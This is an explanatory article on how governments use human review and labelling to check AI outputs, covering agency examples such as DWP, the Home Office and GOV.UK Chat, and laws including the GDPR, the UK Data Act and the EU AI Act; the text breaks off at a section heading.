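# Human review and labelling of AI outputs in government

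## What human review of government AI means

Human review of government AI means that people check what artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce for public agencies. An official may check a single result before it takes effect, or a team may judge a batch of results to measure how often the system is wrong. People call both activities "human in the loop", although the two protect against different things.

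Governments now use AI routinely. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Of these, 1,818 had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, notes that human review is the safeguard people most often propose for AI in high-stakes work. Laws and official guidance often require human review.

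### What the systems produce

An output is what an AI system returns for one input, such as a category, summary, score, draft or answer. What counts as an error depends on the task.

Sorting letters is one of the simpler tasks for government AI. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day that fit none of its standard forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools that process them. One looks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable, such as a mention of suicide or domestic abuse, and adds the document number and a theme to a daily list. The other assigns each remaining letter to one of nine themes, such as "change of address". A sorting error can send a letter to the wrong benefits team, while a missed sign of vulnerability can leave a person in danger off the list.

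Governments also have to sort public replies to consultations on proposed policies. *Consult*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the department's tool for doing this. The tool uses a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to written instructions. The model draws up a list of topics from the replies, then matches each reply to the list. The output for each reply is a set of topics, which may be empty.

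Summaries are longer and harder to judge. An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that condenses the transcript into a short document for the official deciding the claim. The summary can misstate what the applicant said. It can also leave out something that matters to the claim, which a reader who has only the summary cannot notice.

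Some systems score risk, such as the one that flags urgent messages from people who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Claimants send their case managers around 2 million online messages a month. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a statistical model that gives weights to words and phrases in each message and estimates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, the message gets a red flag. The absence of a flag is also an output, because it signals to the case manager that the message can probably wait.

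*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) reports that AI in US public benefits does work ranging from data entry to determining who is eligible. The output may be a draft decision that an official can keep or change, such as the number of hours of home care a person should receive.

Finally, some systems answer the public directly. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that the British government opened to the public in May 2026, replies to questions about taxes, benefits or visas using guidance from the government's website. Its output is a written answer with links to the source pages.

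### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act before an AI output takes effect. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* describes checkpoints at which experts review, validate or override a system's decisions. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself and its output stands unless a person watching it steps in.

Staffing can affect whether an agency keeps humans in the loop or on the loop. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on, which would put humans on the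 loop. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event and favoured humans in the loop.

Other writers define these terms differently. *Human Agency and Oversight*, which reproduces the definitions of a European Union expert group, takes "in the loop" to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that this is often neither possible nor desirable. This is a weaker standard than requiring a person to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a category, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines "in the loop" more broadly, to include giving feedback, validating outputs, making decisions and labelling data. Under that definition, an agency whose staff label some old outputs twice a year has a human in the loop just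 as much as an agency whose officials sign every decision.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the looseness of "human in the loop" to its metaphor. Early diagrams of remotely operated machines showed a real loop, in which information came in from sensors, commands went out to motors, and a person could sit between them. The outcome of an administrative decision does not routinely flow back to the places the information came from, so an official who approves a wrong letter may never hear of the mistake. Wilson and colleagues conclude that "human in the loop" often suggests safety without describing any particular check, and they call this habit "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

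Government departments usually use the phrase to describe a design principle. The Home Office means that officials cannot decide an asylum claim with the tool alone, while DSIT means that Consult's users can relabel and modify themes. Suppliers tend to use it to describe a way of dividing up work. In GovLoop's *Why Human-in-the-Loop Is the Architecture for Government AI*, for example, Chris Radich, who has held senior roles at software firms including UiPath and Salesforce, calls it an "architectural pattern" for moving work between AI, automation and people.

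### Approving a case and measuring a system

Case review means checking one output and then approving, changing or rejecting it. A reviewer who spots an error can stop that output and protect the person it concerns.

Sampled evaluation means labelling a sample of outputs in order to estimate how often the system errs. A label is a person's recorded judgement of an output against stated criteria, for example "accurate" or "inaccurate". (DWP also calls the theme that its software gives a letter a "label". That theme is an output, and a label in the sense used here is a person's verdict on whether the theme is right.)

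*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight into real-time and systemic. In its examples, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report on one patient, and a designer provides systemic oversight by watching for declining performance over many cases and eventually retraining the system. Systemic oversight includes both measuring performance, which sampled evaluation does, and repairing the system.

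An office can approve AI outputs before release without measuring how often they are wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to draft 1,000 letters a week, and an official reads and approves each one before it goes out. After a year the office has some 50,000 approvals on file, but it does not know how many of those letters gave the wrong amount, because an official who misses an error approves the letter like any other. Another office sends the same number of letters without approval, but its staff check 500 of them, picked at random, against the case files. They find 10 wrong, so the office can estimate that about 2% of its letters contain an error, or 20 a week. It cannot help most of the people who receive those 20, because it does not know who they are.

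Human review can correct individual outputs or measure how often a system gets them wrong, and real systems lean towards one or the other, sometimes at different points in their lives. When the Home Office piloted its asylum summaries in 2024, technical specialists checked every summary before any decision-maker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This kept bad summaries out of live cases and also produced an error rate. The tool went into full operation on 27 April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked how the department would monitor for summaries with errors or gaps. In *Asylum*, a written answer given the day after launch, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. The approach to continuing evaluation of the summaries themselves was still "being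 set out", and the minister gave no error rate for the live tool.

No official approves GOV.UK Chat's answers before users read them. Under the heading "Human review", the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of the tool published during testing, mentions only the user, whom the service encourages to check the linked pages. For the first of two public pilots, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, and the accuracy score rose from 76% to 90% over successive versions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). At the launch, the Government Digital Service (2026) described the chatbot as "monitored and evaluated". The system is well measured, but about one answer in ten still falls short by this measure. The service explains that many of these answers are incomplete rather than false, but one of them could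 still cause someone to miss a deadline.

DWP's flags for urgent messages combine the two. In 2024 the model found 79.7% of the urgent messages, but only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent. Case managers can add or remove flags, and they still read unflagged messages as part of their normal work, so an urgent message the model misses should be delayed rather than ignored. The figures also depend on the staff who labelled the messages used to train and test the model. DWP acknowledges that these staff flagged only messages with particular key words. An urgent message without those words could therefore be labelled non-urgent, and the figures would not count it as a miss.

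Case review has a similar blind spot, because reviewers can catch errors only in the cases they see. The team that assesses DWP's daily list of vulnerable people sees only those the scanner has flagged. It could approve every entry correctly and still learn nothing about the letters the scanner did not flag. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece, describes the same dependence at the US border, where agents cannot watch the whole line themselves and go where the software in the surveillance towers sends an alert. To count the cases a system misses, someone has to label a sample that includes unflagged cases.

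How much a case reviewer can check is also disputed. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that when AI takes over the analysis, reviewers can verify it only by redoing it, which uses up the time the system was meant to save. Asylum summaries are a good example, because only someone who has read the transcript can tell what is missing. In the Home Office pilot, officials with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and several said the summary refreshed their memory of the case. But participants logged their own times, and the logs don't show whether they were faster because they understood the case sooner or because they read the transcript less carefully.

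Experiments have found that reviewers miss many errors, so measurement is more important where agencies rely on case review. But relying on review can also lead them to measure less. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may neglect thorough testing because they assume human checks will catch any problems.

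### Why a language model needs human labels

Programmers test ordinary software by giving it an input and comparing the result with the one they expect. They can test parts of GOV.UK Chat this way. The program uses fixed patterns to detect email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers in common formats, and rejects any question that contains one. A tester can type in an email address and see, without relying on anyone's opinion, whether the program rejects it.

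The answers themselves are different. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that established techniques still work for the conventional code around a language model, while the model's outputs are open-ended text, and the same question can have several valid answers. No single expected result exists to compare with. The task, moreover, is a description in words. In the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the developers list six criteria for a good response:

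- it strictly follows the government guidance that the system has retrieved;
- it addresses the question, or deals correctly with one that is out of scope;
- its facts match the published sources;
- it includes all necessary details;
- it is consistent;
- it avoids inappropriate content that could damage the government's reputation.

Checking whether an answer includes "all necessary details" requires a judgement about which details are necessary. For example, if a parent asks how to apply for free childcare, the answer may or may not need to say who is eligible. A program can search the answer for the word "eligible", but it would pass a sentence that gets the rules wrong. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) lists keyword rules and measures of similarity in meaning among the possible checks, and human validation for the subjective ones. GOV.UK Chat's developers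 use both subject specialists and automated evaluators, which are AI models that grade another system's outputs. They have also compiled test questions, each with an "ideal answer", though deciding what belongs in an ideal answer also requires judgement.

In Consult, software confirms that each output has the required data structure. That check can catch a garbled list of topics, but it cannot show whether a reply about the price of vegetables belongs under "making healthy food cheaper" or "freedom of choice". To find that out, DSIT had two policy advisers label 200 replies to each of three consultation questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference labels, the human answers treated as correct when scoring a system. The two policy advisers, who had both worked on the original consultation, agreed with each other on the themes in the replies 62% of the time.

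## Why laws and official guidance require human review

Laws and official guidance treat a person's judgement as protection against mistakes by AI, even though people often disagree about the right answer, as DSIT's two policy advisers did. Those who draft and defend such rules give four reasons: a person can notice facts the system lacks, someone must answer for the decision, the person affected needs someone to appeal to, and agencies score outputs against human judgement. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and the rules differ in how far they ensure those conditions are met.

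### Testing the four reasons

An official may know something that is missing from the data an AI system receives. Suppose a system recommends stopping a benefit because the claimant missed two appointments. An official who telephones may learn that the claimant was in hospital. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, advised reviewers to weigh up a recommendation, consider all the input data and take account of additional factors. Reviewers cannot do this if they see only a risk score; they need another source of facts, such as the case file or the claimant, and time to consult it. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) cites the researcher Ben Green's objection that rules on human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do.

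The need for someone to answer for a decision is partly constitutional. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, warns that public bodies now take important decisions without "an accountable and identifiable human being". A named official gives a court or a parliamentary committee someone to question. But an official who signed a recommendation without understanding it can explain little beyond the fact that the system made it. An agency is still responsible if it leaves the official out. Under UK guidance, as Yorke reads it, the body that uses a tool is responsible for the outputs, even if it bought the tool from a supplier. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), thinks that in practice large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations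 are often worse placed to prevent harm.

Appealing to a human reviewer lets people explain why a decision about them is wrong. This helps only those who know there is something to appeal, and the committee heard that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. People also have little reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour. Appeals can therefore correct some wrongful refusals, but they are a poor guide to how often a system makes mistakes.

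The use of human judgement as the standard for scoring is a reason for sampled evaluation more than for case review. When an agency reports that a classifier is 90% accurate, it usually means that the classifier gave the same answer as human labellers in 90% of cases. Those labels are judgements too, and Yorke cautions that they "may be wrong in some cases". Most of the legal duties below concern individual decisions and rest on the other three reasons.

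### Article 22 of the EU GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the version that the UK inherited, which is close to the EU text. This version allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

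An organisation that uses automated decisions under these exceptions must have safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. In guidance that the ICO quoted in 2019, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, requires the reviewer to have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and to assess the data thoroughly.

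Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though each member state decides whether its regulator may fine public authorities. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on the ride-hailing company Uber.

### The UK rules and "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten this part of it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the regulator's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

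Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An agency may now leave many significant decisions to a machine, provided it complies with Article 22C. That article requires the agency to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

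Article 22B is stricter about special categories of data, such as health, ethnicity and religion. An agency may use a machine alone to make a significant decision from such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. This affects much government work, such as deciding disability benefit claims, which depends on health data.

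The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 22D also lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

Different tests apply to the police and the intelligence services. The police may omit the safeguards when they need an exemption for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The threshold for the intelligence services is much lower. Their decisions fall outside the rule on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if no one uses it.

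For everyone else, the fullest official reading of the phrase is draft guidance from 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, lists what the person involved should do or have:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
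- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects people to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. The review must also come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. If the human resources manager, who could decide otherwise, reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the decision has meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, contrasts this kind of real influence with a "rubber stamp".

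An agency can write criteria such as authority and training into a job description, but it is harder to show that an official thought about a particular case. The ICO asks for a record of how the person took part. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO also wanted monitoring reports to identify reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had made a genuine assessment. Their decisions might count as solely automated. Agreement alone proves little, since careful reviewers of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly all the time.

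A decision that receives only token review therefore counts in law as automated, though the agency may believe its officials made it. The agency must then give people the Article 22C safeguards, which it may never have set up, and if the decision used health data, it also needs a basis under Article 22B. A breach of either article falls in the higher band of fines, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

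The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an agency is making an automated decision, from human intervention, which the person affected can request afterwards. The later reviewer needs much the same authority and training as the first, along with the original facts and any new evidence from the person affected. The agency must act within one month, or three if the request is complex. The ICO also advises agencies to track how often these reviews change the outcome, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. A low rate would be less informative, because people who challenge decisions are not a random sample.

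The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the new regulator still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

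### Decisions that AI only advises on

Much government AI is used to score, summarise or recommend, while an official makes the decision. If that official's involvement is meaningful, Articles 22B and 22C do not apply, however strongly the output shaped the result. A claimant refused by an automated system can therefore demand human review under Article 22C, but one refused by an official who relied on an AI summary cannot, although an ordinary appeal may be open.

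The gap is narrower in the EU. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The score may therefore fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that English law already has a rule for advice from AI. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education thought the council could not manage the selection in time, judged its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry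 out the original plan.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, examined whether that order was lawful. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not adequately informed himself. Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps the Tameside duty of inquiry.

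Huq applies this reasoning to officials who receive AI recommendations. When an output materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far the official should inquire depends on the statute that gives the power to decide and on how heavily the official relies on the output. The law firm Browne Jacobson makes a similar argument in *AI in local decision making*, and warns that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs.

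The duty is hard to enforce. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what inquiries to make. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision.

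Huq's position is an interpretation of older cases, and judges may not adopt it. Lord Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on the ways in which judicial review "is and is not yet adequately suited" to scrutinising AI. If judges do accept Huq's argument, agencies will need more than careful reviews of individual cases, because reviewing one case does not show how reliable a system is. A duty that arises from a single decision could therefore require agencies to evaluate a sample of the system's outputs. A court that found a breach could quash the decision and order the authority to make it again.

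### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers automated decisions and advice, because its duties depend on what a system is for. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex to the Act lists many of these, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act exempts some tools for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and intervene in the system's operation. The article also refers to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Article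 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Yorke points out that a public body may be both provider and deployer if it builds a classifier on a bought-in model and puts it into service under its own name.

A deployer that has reason to think a system poses certain risks must suspend its use, and authorities can order a system to be withdrawn or recalled. The Act provides for fines, but member states decide how far these apply to their own public authorities. People can complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, get an explanation.

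Agencies do not yet have to meet these high-risk duties. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that will supervise and assess systems.

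Older government systems have even longer to comply. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software. A benefits office that leaves the design of its existing system alone could therefore run it without meeting Articles 14 and 26 for more than two and a half years after they start to apply to new stand-alone systems.

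### The United States, Canada and the UK's AI Playbook

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget sent US federal agencies a memorandum, M-25-21, on their use of AI. Its strictest requirements concern "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision. Agencies must train the people who operate such a system, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They must also test the system before use and monitor it afterwards. An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

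Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires more human involvement when a system's effects could be more serious. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while the system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower ones. The government enforces the directive internally, without fines like those the GDPR allows.

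The UK government's AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service published in 2025, is guidance for departments and carries no penalties of its own. One of its principles is that officials should have "meaningful human control" at the right stage. It calls for people to validate high-risk decisions and to have effective ways to intervene, but leaves each department to decide what that involves.

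Critics can still use the Playbook's principles. *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), commissioned by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, assesses the Home Office's asylum tools against similar principles, including human control, and against human rights, equality and data protection law. It finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions. That criticism concerns evidence about the tools, so the Home Office cannot answer it just by pointing out that an official decides every claim.

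### What the rules leave to agencies

Yorke read 37 policy documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, that were current in late October 2026. They range from the AI Act to departmental policies and guides for auditors. Under both the UK and EU documents, organisations should test AI outputs before use, monitor them, test again after changes and have people review them where the stakes are high. The documents leave organisations important choices about how to do these things.

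The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to define metrics and thresholds before they test, but lets them choose ones that suit the system's purpose. The Playbook tells departments to find objective measures but doesn't name a common one. A cross-government testing framework comes closest to setting a pass mark, with the example that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That figure is only an illustration, and whether it is high enough depends on the task. One unacceptable output in five might be tolerable in a first sort of consultation replies, but would be alarming in letters that tell people what benefit they will receive.

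A language model can give different answers to the same input, and a guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times to check for consistency. The AI Act requires consistent performance. Neither document specifies how much variation is too much or how to report it.

Organisations also largely set their own routing rules, which determine which outputs a person sees. UK guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers, and the testing framework recommends testing the triggers that hand a case to a person. It also suggests checking whether users without technical training can spot invented facts, bias or irrelevant answers. But an agency still has to decide how to tell that an output is uncertain, and this choice can make a large difference. In Yorke's experiment, one threshold sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs to reviewers,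 depending on how the same model was set up.

Yorke is concerned that organisations can test a system in ways that make it look better than it is, without having to explain their choices. Yorke does not treat the freedom to choose tests as a failing in itself, because tasks differ and the people who know a task may be best placed to choose its tests. Yorke proposes a short record for each assessment. It would list the version tested, the cases included and left out, the rule for sending outputs to reviewers, the person responsible and the results that would trigger action. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record would improve oversight.

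The analysis covers only what the documents require, which may differ greatly from what agencies do, and it leaves out the national guidance of EU member states. Yorke classified the passages with help from AI and checked every entry, but reports no measure of agreement with a second reader.

Yorke also looked at what happens when something goes wrong. DWP staff who breach the department's AI security policy can face disciplinary action, and a discriminatory system can lead to a claim under equality law. But the UK documents seldom specify what should happen when a system fails one of its checks.

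## Where people are placed in the workflow

The rules largely let agencies decide which outputs reviewers see and when, so two offices that both promise human review can give their reviewers very different jobs. One reviewer may read every answer before anyone uses it, while another sees only disputed cases. A reviewer's place in the process determines which errors that person can notice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a range of review techniques, from a simple yes or no on the system's recommendation to working with the AI interactively. They say research does not yet show which of these suit public benefits.

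### Approving every output

Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers who answer questions from the public. The British government's Incubator for AI developed it with Citizens Advice, a network of charities that helps people with problems such as debt and housing. An adviser asks Caddy a question, and it searches trusted sources, including GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance, and drafts an answer with links. According to Stanford Law School, a supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the draft. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) reports that supervisors do this for every draft before it reaches an adviser.

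*Introducing Caddy* describes a customer service AI assistant intended for offices where experienced staff already supervise the people who talk to customers. In early results from a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and supervisors dealt with the rest. The Incubator for AI planned to pilot Caddy in government departments, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

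This arrangement takes a lot of staff time. If each check took two minutes, 200 questions a day would occupy a supervisor for 6 hours and 40 minutes. The checks also happen while clients wait, so a busy supervisor causes delays.

The supervisor sees the adviser's question but does not hear the client. Suppose a client mentions that she lives with her partner, and the adviser leaves this out when asking Caddy about her benefits. Caddy's answer may be correct for someone who lives alone, so the supervisor has no reason to reject it. Supervisors can also miss an error if the guidance they check against is out of date.

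### Editing a draft

The person who edits a draft often knows the case better than a supervisor. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested a tool that drafts letters confirming the advice a client has received. The adviser can recognise a sentence that misstates the conversation and correct the letter before sending it.

Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that the charity's advisers generated more than 500 letters in two pilots. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and a further 47% needed minor edits that took less than two or three minutes. That leaves fewer than 8% that needed more work. Advisers still have to read a letter to find out that it needs no changes, so the unchanged letters also take some of their time.

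Editing does not protect the client from the adviser's mistakes. An accurate letter will repeat any wrong advice the adviser gave, and an adviser who has forgotten a promise made during the call may not notice that the draft omits it. An agency that saves both the draft and the final version can see what its staff change, but not how closely they read the letters they leave unchanged.

### Signing off a list before the system applies it

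An agency can also put a person partway through a process to check something the system will use later. In Consult, for example, civil servants can relabel and modify the themes that the system draws from consultation replies. If they do this before the system matches replies to themes, one correction can improve how it matches thousands of replies.

Checking a list of 30 themes takes much less time than checking 5,000 replies, but any mistake the reviewer approves will affect all the replies. Missing themes are especially hard to spot. Consult generates themes from batches of replies and then merges them into a much shorter list. If a concern that only a few people raised is lost in the merging, a reviewer who has not read the replies may never know. The system can also put a reply under the wrong theme, even when every theme on the list is sound.

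### Reviewing refusals

Some wrong decisions do more harm than others, so an agency may let a system grant requests by itself and send only refusals to an official. In a benefits office that grants nine claims in ten, this would cut the number of reviews by 90%. The official could look at the file, contact the claimant and reverse a wrongful refusal, but would never see claims the system wrongly granted.

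Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. A wrongly granted benefit costs public money, and the claimant may later have to pay it back. With medicines, a wrongful approval can be more dangerous than a wrongful denial. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, operates under a temporary waiver of some state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI, separately for approvals and denials, so physicians have to review some of both.

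### Reviewing flagged exceptions

Doctronic's system also sends unusual cases to a physician. It first verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old prescription label or pill bottle. It then checks a national record of prescriptions and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the information conflicts, a physician takes over. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician too.

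In another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, a clinician immediately reviews any case with warning signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

This arrangement lets physicians spend their time on the difficult cases, but the system can flag only problems that appear in its data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the prescription record that Doctronic uses with a full medical record, which may also include recent laboratory results, a pregnancy that the patient has not mentioned, or a hospital note that a doctor has stopped the medicine. Without the full record, a patient whose kidneys are failing can look like a routine case. A physician with only the prescription record may miss the problem too, so sending more cases to physicians would not solve it.

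In May 2026 the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but let them decline. It noted that the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and that clinicians in ordinary primary care often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. For certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding and other warning signs before every refill, and sending the case to a physician if they answer "yes" to any question. This would catch some cases that prescription records do not show, provided patients recognise the signs and answer accurately.

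### Sampling after release

Sampling takes less time because reviewers read only a fraction of the outputs. They do this after the outputs have taken effect. In the last phase of Doctronic's plan, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

A reviewer who finds the same fault several times can have it fixed, and can contact the patients in the sample. No one does this check for the other 900 or more patients that month. Sampling therefore works best for faults that recur, and will probably miss a single unusual mistake. Reviewers may also find an error only after the patient has taken the medicine.

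### Reconsideration on appeal

When human review happens on appeal, the person affected decides whether to request it. If Doctronic's chatbot finds a prescription ineligible for renewal, the patient can get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The doctor can ask questions the chatbot did not, and the patient can supply missing facts.

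An appeal may take much longer than an ordinary check because the reviewer has to consider new evidence, but the agency spends this time only on disputed cases. Appeals will rarely reveal that an unsuitable medicine was approved, because the patient has received what they asked for.

Some tools have no appeals process of their own. DSIT provides none for Consult because the tool makes no decisions. Anyone who thinks officials have misunderstood a consultation reply must raise it with the department that ran the consultation.

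### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent carries out tasks by using other software, for example to send an email or change a record. Doctronic calls its product a "multi-agent AI system". Once the system determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can send the prescription to a pharmacy. For the first 250 patients, a physician must review the renewal just before the system sends it, which is the last point where a mistake is still easy to stop.

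By then the agent has completed several steps, and the physician may see only their results. If the software misread "5 mg" on a pill bottle as "50 mg", the physician could see the wrong dose presented as fact. The check against the prescription record might catch this error. To rule out others, the physician would have to look at the photograph and the patient's answers. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, which makes this review possible, but going through the log takes longer than approving a renewal that looks reasonable.

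An agency can save time by requiring human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Looking up a record might not need approval, while sending a prescription would. This works only if the agency has correctly identified the risky actions, because the AI agent carries out the rest without approval. Doctronic tells pharmacists which prescription renewals come from the AI, so they can question one before handing over the medicine.

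Waiting for approval also reduces the benefit of using an agent. Utah's AI office hopes that AI renewals can cut some waits from weeks to minutes, but that would be hard to do if a physician had to approve each one.

### Recidiviz's staged release

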